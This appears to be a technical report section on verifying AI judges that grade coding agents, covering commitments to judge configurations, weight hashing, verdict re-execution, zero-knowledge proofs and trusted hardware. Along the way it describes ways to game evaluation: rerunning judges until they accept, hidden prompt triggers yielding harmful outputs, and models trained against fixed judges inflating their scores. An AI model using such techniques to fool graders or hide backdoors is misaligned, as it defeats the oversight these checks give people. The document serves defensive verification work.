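The timing of the commitment matters as much as the hashes. Scientists preregister a study before they collect the data so that they can't pick the analysis that gives the answer they want. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that this protection fails when the researcher can already run the model on the data. Similarly, an operator who already holds the report could try ten judges on it, commit to the one that gives the most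 favourable result, and then run the official evaluation.

The agent's developer has to commit too. If the developer can try the judge first, it can have the agent write ten reports and submit one that passes, which again works with probability 0.89. So the developer should hand over the signed root of the log before the operator opens the commitment.

When a panel judges the report, the judges' scores must also be committed, or a late evaluator could copy an earlier score. In *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), each evaluator commits to its score and reveals it only after the deadline. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) uses a similar scheme to fix the scores before anyone discloses which model wrote which answer.

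### What the commitment has to cover

A hash of the weights leaves an operator plenty of ways to change the verdict:

| Missing from the commitment | What the operator could do with the same weights |
|---|---|
| Prompt, rubric and worked examples | Ask for a more lenient reading |
| Chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around each message | Add an instruction that doesn't appear in the prompt |
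| Numerical precision | Round the weights after loading them, which changes some verdicts |
| Adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model | Retrain the judge's behaviour and leave the main file untouched |
| Temperature (the amount of randomness in the output) and random seed | Run the judge again until it accepts |
| Rules for unclear output | Count a garbled answer as an "accept", or as a reason for another run |

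Even if everything else is fixed, someone who can choose the seed can rerun the judge until it gives the verdict they want. A judge that accepts a bad fix in one run out of five will accept it at least once in ten independent runs with probability 0.89. The manifest can prevent this by fixing the number of runs and taking the seed from a public random number drawn after both sides have committed.

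Thomas and colleagues provide a template for the less obvious entries. In it, the researcher defines an invalid output and states what happens after one (for example, one rerun with identical settings, then exclusion) and what rate of invalid outputs would lead them to abandon the model. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) suggests disclosing any bug that surfaces midway, fixing it and rerunning every submission, so that nobody can repair only the result they dislike.

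Standard tools cover part of this. The model-signing format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, puts one signature over a list of hashes for weights, configuration files and tokenizers. The operator would still have to add the prompt, the rubric and the sampling settings.

If the operator reaches a commercial judge model over the internet, it can't hash the model's weights. It can only commit to a version name and trust the provider. This is a weakness because many of the strongest judges are available only this way.

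### Refusing altered weights at load time

A server can check block hashes every time it reads the weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in protected hardware, says its system does this by splitting the model files into 4 KB blocks, so a 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so one 4 KB block of the hash tree holds 128 hashes. The tree adds about 1/128, or 0.8%, to the storage and needs four levels above the data.

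The server receives the root of the tree when it starts. Whenever the program that runs the model reads a block, a Linux kernel component called dm-verity fetches the block, hashes it and checks the hashes up the tree to the root. The program gets the data if the hashes match and a read error if even one bit has changed, so an altered block never reaches the model. This works without changes to the program, and Android phones have used dm-verity to protect their system files for years.

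Checking a signature once after the download is weaker than having dm-verity check every read, because someone who controls the disk could swap the file after the signature check. Checking every read makes loading about 80% slower when nothing is in the cache, but a server usually loads a model only once. After that, the judge runs at full speed, but dm-verity no longer protects the weights, which are now in the graphics processor's memory. The server's owner could also switch dm-verity off. Outsiders therefore need evidence that the check was active, which protected hardware can supply, and evidence that the loaded judge produced the verdict.

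### Why testing the judge's outputs isn't enough

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that an operator would miss many changes to a judge by checking its behaviour instead of its hashes, for instance by giving it 100 old logs and comparing the verdicts with earlier ones. The researchers built AI assistants from six components and recorded a hash of each. They then changed one component at a time and asked evaluators to score the assistants' answers to 120 tasks. With three pairs of models and three random seeds, this gave 7,560 scored answers.

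| Component changed | Answers accepted by fixed rules | Answers accepted by GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Model | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| System prompt | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Tools | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| Document retrieval | 89.0% | 94.6% |
| Supporting software | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Processing of the finished answer | 61.9% | 77.4% |
| Average of the six changes | 88.6% | 94.1% |

Comparing the hashes exposed all six changes, identified the component each time and raised no false alarm on the unchanged assistant.

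The judges were better than the study's title suggests. They had to say whether an answer was good, and most answers still were. GPT-5-nano also accepted more of the unchanged assistant's answers than the rules did. But it did no better when the researchers told it to look for tampering. It flagged 54.0% of the answers from the unchanged assistant and 52.6% of those from the assistant with an altered prompt.

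More testing can't guarantee that an altered system is caught. Let ε be the average total variation distance between the outputs of the original and the altered system on the test inputs. Su and colleagues prove that after N random tests, the chance of flagging the altered system exceeds the chance of wrongly flagging the original by at most Nε. If ε is 0.001, the difference after 100 tests is at most 0.1. If ε is zero, no number of tests can distinguish the two systems.

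The researchers also built such a case by adding a prompt instruction that took effect only when a certain trigger appeared. On ordinary tasks, an assistant based on Qwen2.5-7B made the same decisions as before. On 58 inputs with the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful. Similarly, a judge's prompt could include a line telling it to accept any log that mentions a particular ticket number. A hash of the prompt would reveal that the line had been added, even though old logs wouldn't.

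Hashes reveal only changes to what the manifest lists. When Su and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7, a setting they had deliberately left out of the manifest, a third of the outputs changed and every hash still matched. Moving the trigger into the unlisted chat template also went undetected, and 86% of the triggered outputs were harmful. But a rewording of the prompt failed the check even though it changed no decisions.

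An operator could let someone rule on whether each mismatch is harmless, but that would again allow shopping for a favorable verdict. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a stricter rule from an automated search for trading strategies. The program hashes its evaluation rules before the first result, and any change to them starts a new campaign. It also records every trial, including crashes and refusals, in a chained log. The files also need safe storage, because a hash can confirm a reconstructed file but can't recover a lost one. In one campaign, the frozen specification had gone missing by the time of the final test, and Zhang had to reconstruct it and check it against earlier results.

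### Public and secret judges

If the operator publishes the judge from the start, anyone can test it for bias and rerun its verdicts, but the agent's developer can also train against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against small fixed judges all received very high scores from those judges by the end, but a much larger judge not used in training scored them progressively lower as training continued. The decline was steepest when the training judge gave its score without reasoning first.

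Keeping the judge secret stops the developer from practising against it, but this helps less once the verdicts serve as rewards. Training needs only the judge's scores, not its weights or rubric, so a model can learn to score well with a judge that nobody outside has seen. Outsiders also have to trust that the judge is good. Bicakci would rather have a regulator or standards body keep the manifest, because an agency that maintains its own list of approved judges has a conflict of interest. The regulator or standards body could also test the judge confidentially.

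Delayed disclosure is a compromise that Cruz and Aji propose for testing models, based on the mathematics olympiads. The organisers publish a hash of the encrypted questions, the contestants freeze their models, and everything becomes public after the scoring. Similarly, the operator of the coding judge could open its commitment at the end of each month and let anyone recheck the verdicts. By then the company may have been running a bad fix for weeks. Each opening also makes the secret judge public, so the operator needs a new one every month.

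The operator can also commit to a pool of 20 judge configurations by building a Merkle tree over them and publishing the root. After the agent's developer has committed to its report, a public random number picks one judge, and the operator discloses only that one, with its hashes. A report that exploits a weakness found in just one of the 20 judges then succeeds 5% of the time. The draw doesn't help if all 20 share the weakness, and models from different developers do share many weaknesses. Random choice also makes borderline verdicts depend partly on luck, since judges disagree most on those. An operator could also fill the pool with lenient judges, so someone should test the whole pool beforehand.

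Any fixed judge becomes less reliable as agents adapt to it, so the operator has to replace it according to a rule set in advance. Otherwise, the operator could use "the judge was out of date" as an excuse to shop for a preferred verdict. The rule can be based on a date or a measurement. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tracks the gap between the share of answers a judge accepts and the share that pass a hidden check, which is never used as a training signal. Suppose the coding judge accepts 80% of fixes in January and 92% in March, while 70% pass the hidden tests in both months. The gap has grown from 10 points to 22, so the judge is due for replacement.

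Thomas and colleagues go further and commit to a judge that doesn't exist yet, the first model released after the commitment that meets stated criteria. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models, in two tasks where they knew there was no effect. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect was absent on the next model in 17 of 23 cases in one task and 32 of 44 in the other. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because a false effect there meant that the model picked one of two options at least 53 times out of 100, which a coin would do 31% of the time. Some of those effects were probably due to chance and would have vanished anyway.

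The wait would be short, about two weeks on average for the models in that study. But the operator can't test the judge before committing to it, so the criteria have to include a competence test that the new model must pass before it judges anything, such as solving a few of the tasks itself.

### A committed judge can still be a bad one

A commitment shows that the operator chose the judge before the report arrived, but not that the choice was good. Gozel's judge, which passed more than 90% of the candidates on one task despite a fault it had itself described, would have passed just as many if its hash had been published beforehand. In the sealed experiment in *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying the rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

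A committed judge can still be biased. An operator that wants its agent to do well can commit to a judge it knows is lenient towards that agent, then follow every step of the protocol. It can't tailor the judge to a particular report, but it may not need to. One remedy is to publish, with the commitment, how many bad fixes the judge accepted on a test set that someone else chose. Another is to let a party that distrusts the agent pick the judge from a list of competent ones.

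Planted behaviour is harder to deal with. If someone trains a hidden trigger into the judge before the operator hashes the weights, the published hash will be that of the tampered judge, which will then pass every later check against it. An auditor would have to find the trigger by testing. Su and colleagues estimate that if a fraction ρ of inputs activates the trigger, finding it takes an expected 1/ρ probes or more. For a trigger that occurs in one log out of a million, that is at least a million probes.

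## Checking that the committed judge produced the verdict

A commitment identifies the judge the operator promised to run, but it doesn't prove that this judge produced the verdict. After committing, the operator could send the log to a cheaper or more lenient model, or type "accept" into the results file by hand. Every hash would still match when the operator opened the commitment, because nothing yet ties the verdict to the committed judge and the log.

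Servers also run models incorrectly by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of companies that host the open model Kimi K2. Some scored only 61% to 72% for similarity to a reference version, based on rough statistics of how the model used tools. The paper also cites a bug at Anthropic that kept its servers from choosing the most likely next token and went unnoticed for weeks.

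Someone else can run the judge again and compare the results, which is re-execution, or the operator can supply a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced the verdict. (Attestation by protected hardware is a third way.)

### Rerunning a random sample

For re-execution, a second party, the checker, needs the committed weights, the manifest, the redacted log and the random seed. The checker runs the judge and compares the verdict with the one on file. Rechecking everything could double the cost of judging, so the checker draws a random sample. If the operator substituted a fraction f of the verdicts, the chance that k checks include at least one of them is

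P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 2% of verdicts have been substituted, a random sample of 200 has a 1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98 probability of including at least one of them. This probability is practically the same for 10,000 verdicts as for ten million, so a judge that produces more verdicts doesn't need more checks. The operator has to publish a Merkle root over the logs, seeds and verdicts before anyone draws the sample, or it could alter the records of just the cases that the checker asks for.

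Sampling is unlikely to catch rare substitutions. An operator who swaps one verdict out of 10,000 has a 98% chance of escaping 200 checks. If 300 checks find no mismatch, the checker can rule out a substitution rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. So if one verdict decides a major release, the checker should rerun that verdict rather than rely on the sample.

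The checker can also target the verdicts that the operator is more likely to have substituted. Suppose the operator changed 200 of 10,000 verdicts from "reject" to "accept", and 7,000 of the recorded verdicts are acceptances. If the checker samples only acceptances, the substituted fraction f rises from 2% to 2.9%, and the chance of detection rises from 98.2% to 99.7%.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

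A mismatch proves substitution only if an honest rerun would have matched, and often it wouldn't. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1234 to 1230, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which it rounds to 1240. A language model performs billions of such additions, and the software on the graphics processor uses the order that is fastest for the size of the job.

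Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, attributes most of the variation to batching, not to the common explanation that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size changes the order of the additions. The company asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the output should never vary, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 placing Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

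A judge that is almost evenly split between "accept" and "reject" could flip in the same way, and a judge that writes out its reasoning first can diverge at many more points.

One remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. It increased the time a smaller model took to produce 1,000 short replies from 26 seconds to 42, although Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise the software. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since reported minimal slowdown from similar software for its V4 models.

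### Tolerating small differences

The checker can instead accept small differences and look for ones too large for rounding to explain. The Token-DiFR method from Karvonen and colleagues does this with the random seed. A model gives every possible next token i a score ℓ_i. Many servers then add random noise g_i, generated from the seed and scaled by the temperature T, and output the token with the highest total:

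z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

The checker uses the same seed, so it gets the same noise and almost the same totals. For each token in the operator's record it computes

δ = (highest total) − (total of the recorded token)

If the tokens agree, as more than 98% did in the experiments, δ is zero. If the checker's totals are 7.31 for "accept" and 7.29 for "reject", and the operator recorded "reject", δ is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. A δ of 3 would be hard to explain innocently. The checker caps extreme values of δ, averages δ over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

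Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Token-DiFR almost perfectly detected weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16, a common way to cut costs, within 300 tokens (AUC above 0.999, measured over false-alarm rates of at most 1%). Subtler changes, such as lower precision in the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On the largest model, when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips, the basic version couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Counting rare large differences more heavily fixed this.

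Checking a judgement costs less than producing it, because the checker already has the full text and can process it in one pass, typically three to five times as fast as writing it. For a 6,000-token judgement, 200 checks cover 1.2 million tokens, which costs a few dollars at the prices Karvonen and colleagues mention.

Unlike a typical chatbot reply, a bare "accept" is only a token or two, far short of the 300 needed for the check. The operator should therefore store the judge's written reasoning as well. Otherwise the checker has to pool hundreds of verdicts, which tests the set as a whole but not any single verdict. An operator could also exploit near ties by flipping only the verdicts where the two totals are almost equal and blaming the mismatches on rounding.

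Fingerprints of the model's internal values need far less text. The operator compresses the numbers inside the model at each token into a short code, and the checker recomputes it. The version from Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. In the easier cases it needed about half as many bytes as TOPLOC, an earlier method that records the largest internal values. But a fingerprint shows only that the internal values match the text. The operator could write "accept" by hand, run the committed judge over that text, and submit a valid fingerprint for a verdict the judge never gave. So fingerprints can supplement the seed check for verdicts but can't replace it.

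### Exact reruns from a record of the conditions

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows how to close the loophole for near ties without slowing the judge down. The operator keeps its fast software and records the chip type, the exact weights, how the model is split across chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the judge runs, so the record grows by only one whole number per step. When all of these were the same, repeated runs agreed to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type. The exceptions were some models with weights stored as small integers, where the software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

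The checker doesn't need the same chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia chips, and compared it with the real hardware on the model Qwen3-4B. In one test it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values of an attention block, one of the model's main components. Rounding errors then become useful evidence, because changing the chip, software version or batch size usually changes them.

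Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 sequences a day, each 6,000 tokens long, would take about three server processors for the raw arithmetic, and at least ten times as many with the imitation included. This assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. A company that runs a large judge could afford that. So far the program handles only Nvidia chips and models that use all their weights for every token, so it can't yet check most of the strongest models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

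### Committing the evidence first and examining it later

Every form of re-execution requires the judge's weights. Anyone can rerun an open-weight judge, but an operator with a secret judge would have to hand it to the checker, along with the logs. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft, proposes a way around this for a much harder case, a treaty between rival states that both want to inspect each other's AI data centres:

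1. Devices on the network cables hash everything that enters or leaves the servers. The inspecting side receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
2. Later, the inspecting side picks hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
3. The owner feeds this data into an isolated room inside its own facility. The room holds at least three computer systems from separate supply chains, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party.
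4. Each system checks the data against the hashes and reruns the model from the recorded conditions.
5. If the systems agree, a minimal result leaves the room, and both sides see it.

The powerful machine that does the rerun might be compromised, so a small trusted device gives it only the inputs and withholds the recorded output. That way, the machine can't simply return the expected answer. The owner fails the check if it can't produce data that matches a hash. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different output, the cause may be a technical fault, and the two sides investigate.

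Collecting evidence first also makes records of the judging harder to fake. The operator can't know which tests a checker will run next year, so any fakes would also have to pass tests run with better software.

Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts would find its mistakes. A company and its auditor need much less. The company could publish a Merkle root over each day's inputs, outputs and batch sizes, and a sample could be chosen using a public random number. The auditor could then rerun the sample on an offline machine in the company's building, so the weights would never leave. The auditor would have to trust that machine, and the company would have to trust the auditor with the logs.

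### Zero-knowledge proofs of a verdict

With a zero-knowledge proof, no outsider needs the weights. The operator proves that it knows weights matching the published hash, and that the judge with these weights produces the stated verdict from the given input. For the coding judge, the public part would be the hash, the model's architecture, the prompt, the redacted log, the seed and the verdict. The weights and all intermediate values stay private. The input can stay private too, as in *NanoZK* (2026), which helps if the log contains customer data.

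To prove this, the operator first turns the network into *constraints*, equations that hold only if each step of the calculation is right. Take one artificial neuron with inputs 3 and 2 and secret weights 4 and −5. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

a = w₁ · x₁ = 4 · 3 = 12

b = w₂ · x₂ = −5 · 2 = −10

s = a + b = 2

y = max(0, s) = 2

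The first three lines are already equations. The last isn't a simple sum or product, so many systems use a public table of allowed pairs (s, y) and require (2, 2) to be in it. Checking one token from a small language model with 250,000 parameters takes about 9.4 million constraints.

The operator commits to all the values, and only then receives a random number r. In simplified form, let e₁, …, e_n be the errors in the n constraints, each zero if its equation holds, and combine them into

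E(r) = e₁r + e₂r² + … + e_n rⁿ

If every equation holds, E(r) is zero for any r. If even one fails, E is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n, so it is zero for at most n values of r. Typical systems draw r from about 2^254 possible values, so with 9.4 million constraints a false calculation passes with a probability below 10^−69. The operator then proves that E(r) is zero without revealing the values behind it. Verification can be much faster than the calculation because one random test replaces millions of separate checks.

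The verifier learns that whoever made the proof knows weights that match the hash and give this verdict on this input. The verifier also learns the judge's architecture, because the constraints mirror it. The proof covers only what is in the statement, so the statement has to include the seed.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) first applied such proofs to evaluation results for models of any common type. A developer proves that the model gave each of its answers to the test questions, and publishes the proofs with the hash of the weights. Later, a user who doubts an answer can demand a proof that a model with the same hash produced it. The developer can also add a proof that reveals only the final score. With that, the operator of a secret judge could prove that the judge accepted, say, 8 of 100 bad fixes chosen by somebody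 else, without revealing the weights or the individual verdicts.

Proofs don't have to delay decisions. South and colleagues suggest letting the model answer immediately and providing the proof minutes or hours later, or only when someone challenges the answer.

### How large a judge anyone can prove

Proving takes far more work than running the model. The best-known system for language models is zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives its figures for the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B, which appear here beside two of the models that South and colleagues tried:

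| System | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 15 KB | 0.03 s |
| South and colleagues, small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB | 2.69 s |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 s | 183 KB | 2.36 s |

zkLLM took 803 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's pass over 2,048 tokens. When checking a finished text, one pass can cover the whole text, as with re-execution, and Cankaya calculates on that basis. At 803 seconds each, proofs for a sample of 200 verdicts would take one processor just under two days. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate of 18 days for a single 2,000-token answer, but this assumes a separate proof for each token and is probably far too pessimistic for checking a finished text.

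The largest model with any published proof by late 2026 is Llama-2-70B, in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026). This was a single run, and the method proves only a random sample of the model's layers. If the operator used a different model, most layers would be wrong and a small sample would expose it. But an operator who tampers with only one of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers escapes a sample of eight with probability 0.9. The layers in these proofs were also selected using the committed record rather than an outside random number, so an operator could keep making harmless changes to the record until the sample misses the altered layer.

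Other systems from November 2026 work on speed and exactness. *Sable* (2026) proves a model's output to the last bit and took 92 seconds for one input of about 4,000 tokens, after a one-time set-up of roughly 24 minutes per machine. A single processor core can verify the result. Sable doesn't have a zero-knowledge mode yet, so it shows that the calculation was right but doesn't guarantee that the weights stay secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) covers complete replies, including the randomness in choosing each token, but on small models such as Qwen3-0.6B. Without a graphics processor, proving is slow even for tiny models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57 tokens per minute for a 270-million-parameter model.

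### Whether the cost comes from the method

The table gives some evidence that the proof method affects proving time more than model size does. zkLLM handled a model about 28,000 times larger than the small language model in a seventh of the time, though on different hardware. South and colleagues used a general tool that accepts any network, while zkLLM uses proofs designed for the parts of a language model and runs them on a graphics processor.

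In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs are feasible at frontier scale, though their argument concerns training rather than judging. An earlier estimate had put the overhead of proving a training run at about 500,000 times the computation of the training itself. They attribute this overhead to two practices in existing systems, which prove everything in one piece and first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Because of the conversion, the proof is about a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed.

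In their design, the chip runs the ordinary calculation and hashes selected intermediate results as it goes. An auditor later picks a step, and the developer reruns it and supplies its values. A proof then shows that these values match the earlier hashes and that a random selection of the operations between them is correct under the chip's own rounding. Because the proof never repeats the whole calculation, they expect it to add only 2% to 10% overhead to training.

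That figure is mostly an estimate. They measured the overhead of making training repeatable, at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors, but they list thirteen open problems and think a working prototype is about three years away. Later work has demonstrated some of the parts for running a model. *Sable* and *FlashProve-Next* prove the chip's actual arithmetic, and *Seal, Then Sample* shows that sampling can scale to models with 70 billion parameters. No system combines exact arithmetic, full secrecy and a model of that size.

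Sampling steps within a single calculation also gives less assurance for a judge than for a training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues support sampling with the PCP theorem, a computer science result that lets a verifier check a long proof by reading a few random places. This works because the prover first rewrites the proof so that any error shows up almost everywhere. Raw intermediate results don't have this property, and one altered number near the end can turn "reject" into "accept". The trade-off between computation and assurance is most extreme in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The operator commits to all intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and opens only those along a random path through the network, which the verifier checks in 12 milliseconds. This takes thousands of times less computation than zkLLM, but it reveals some of the weights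 and can easily miss a small change. The sample should therefore always include a judge's final steps, and a disputed verdict should be checked with a full proof.

### Choosing between the two

| | Re-execution | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the weights | The operator and the checker, or an isolated machine | Only the operator |
| Extra cost | At most about one more run for each verdict checked | Minutes of processor time for each verdict proved with a 7- or 13-billion-parameter judge, and longer for larger ones |
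| What outsiders still have to trust | That the checker is honest, the sample is random and the tolerance isn't too generous | That the proof software has no bugs and the set-up was honest |

The set-up matters because some proof systems depend on public parameters that someone creates from a secret number, and anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs. The experiments in *Seal, Then Sample* used parameters that the researchers generated themselves. This is fine for a test, but an operator who could gain from a forged proof should not generate the parameters.

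Converting Llama-2-13B to whole numbers for zkLLM made it only slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 6.520 to 6.528 (lower is better). A few borderline verdicts could still differ, so an operator who plans to use such proofs should commit to the converted judge and use it from the start.

Like the commitment, neither method shows that the judge is any good. If the judge overlooks the skipped test in the coding log, a rerun will repeat the mistake, and a proof will confirm that the committed weights produced "accept".

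For an open-weight judge, re-execution is the obvious choice because it takes little compute and the weights are public. If the judge is secret, the operator could let an auditor rerun a sample of its verdicts on site and, if the model is small enough, reserve full proofs for disputed verdicts. If the judge is a commercial model behind an internet service, only the provider could rerun it or prove its output, and probably no one can yet come close to producing full proofs for the strongest commercial models.

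## Running the evaluation inside trusted hardware

If a judge is too large for a zero-knowledge proof and too secret for an outsider to rerun, the operator can still run it where nobody can interfere. Ordinary software can keep out the coding agent, but keeping out the computer's owner requires special hardware.

### Keeping the agent away from the grader

The agent needs a workspace it can write to. The grader, the reference answers and the score files belong outside it, where the agent can't read or change them.

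*ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to test whether agents can design computer hardware. In one of its 20 challenges, the agent writes a rule for which data a processor drops when its cache is full. The agent edits a C++ file in its own workspace and submits it through a *connector*, a program that offers only a few actions. The connector passes the file to a separate container (an isolated software environment), which compiles it, simulates a processor that uses the rule and returns the processor's speed. In some settings the agent can also run its own experiments, but only the container produces official scores.

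Wang and colleagues also limit what the agent can learn from the grader. The connector checks the agent's requests to read the simulator's source code against a blocklist and records any it refuses. In the two harder settings, the first valid score ends the session, so the agent can't keep submitting designs until one scores well. The container reports a failed build or a timeout as such, not as a low score.

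For the invoice bug, the agent would submit its change, and the operator would apply it to a clean copy of the software in a container with the hidden tests. The agent's code still runs in that container during the tests, so the program that records the results must also be inaccessible to that code.

None of this restricts whoever administers the computer, or the cloud company that owns it.

### From start-up to a signed verdict

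A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or secure enclave, is a part of a computer that the chip shields from the computer's owner. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a TEE lets users get evidence about the running software from the chip instead of from the hardware's operator. Newer TEEs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, can hold a whole virtual machine. Some Nvidia graphics processors used to run large models, such as the H100, also have this protection.

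With a TEE, judging the invoice fix could go like this:

1. The virtual machine starts. The chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the machine keeps in memory. It destroys the key when the machine stops.
2. Each layer of software hashes the next layer before starting it. The combined hash is called the *measurement*.
3. The agent's developer wants to check the judge and sends a fresh nonce. The chip returns a signed report with the measurement, the nonce and a public key that the TEE has just generated.
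4. The developer checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the value that the approved software should give.
5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the log so that only this TEE can read it. The owner of a secret judge does the same with the weights.
6. The TEE decrypts the log and the weights and runs the judge.
7. It signs the verdict together with hashes of the log, the weights and the rest of the judge configuration.

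One common way to combine the hashes in step 2 is

m_i = H(m_{i−1} ‖ H(layer i))

where the layers are, for example, the firmware, the operating system, the container software and the program that runs the judge. A change to any layer changes the final value M. The report in step 3 is then

A = Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ pk)

where pk is the TEE's new public key. The nonce stops the operator from presenting last week's report, from a time when the right judge was running.

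The signature is hard to forge because each chip derives its signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that authenticate the matching public keys. A judge's weights often load after start-up, so the TEE hashes them as they load. Alternatively, the measured software can contain the root of the weights' hash tree and check each block of weights against it. The attestation report then also gives outsiders evidence that this check was active.

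A measurement can show what a program does only if someone can connect it to readable source code. With *reproducible builds*, the same source code always compiles to exactly the same program, so anyone can compile it and calculate the expected measurement. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that one honest person who gets a different value can expose substituted software by publishing it. For programs that are hard to build reproducibly, *Attestable Builds* proposes compiling inside a TEE, which can then attest that the program came from a particular version of the source code.

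The public key in the report is meant to tie the conversation to the TEE that produced the report. Without that link, an attacker could show the developer a genuine report but collect the log on another machine. Common ways of making the link may not be enough, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding the evidence to an encrypted internet connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection so that a client verified one server but sent its data to another. The flaw affects real systems, including the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

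### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Testing a company's model over the internet means sending the company the test questions, and the company may then train on them, deliberately or by accident. The company, in turn, rarely lets outsiders copy its weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. They cite the ARC-AGI benchmark, whose evaluators tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully secret ones.

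On August 27, 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google DeepMind and several partners had used a TEE to keep both secrets. The participants had these roles:

| Participant | Role |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Supplied the weights and code of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Google Cloud | Hosted the TEE |
| MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks | Supplied unreleased prompts from its AILuminate benchmark |
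| AVERI, an institute for AI auditing | Encrypted these prompts, decrypted the outputs and judged them |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Ran a second evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context |
| OpenMined, a nonprofit | Supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange |

The evaluation ran on a Google Cloud virtual machine with Intel TDX and one Nvidia H100 with 80 GB of memory. The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The evaluators couldn't see Gemini's weights. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

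Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner gathers its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code. Both confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts the TEE and pays for it. This party can switch the TEE off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the TEE for a signed hash of its software.
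4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark, which the other uses to develop its code.
5. Each side uploads its real assets and code, with confidential parts of the code redacted if necessary.
6. Each side receives the other's redacted code, along with an attestation that the hidden parts call only permitted functions. It then approves the code or refuses.
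7. Once both have approved, the TEE runs the code and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

The redaction in steps 5 and 6 solves a problem that encryption alone can't. Google doesn't want to show AVERI all its code, but AVERI can't safely send secret prompts to code that might copy them out of the TEE. Trask and colleagues observe that even a secret program consists of small operations that aren't secret. A language model is a series of additions, multiplications and similar steps from public libraries such as PyTorch, and the trade secret is how they are combined. So Google can black out passages of its code if a tool called syft-restrict confirms that they call only functions on an agreed *allow-list*. The list can include functions that add two arrays of numbers, but not functions that open a network connection or write data where it could leave the TEE.

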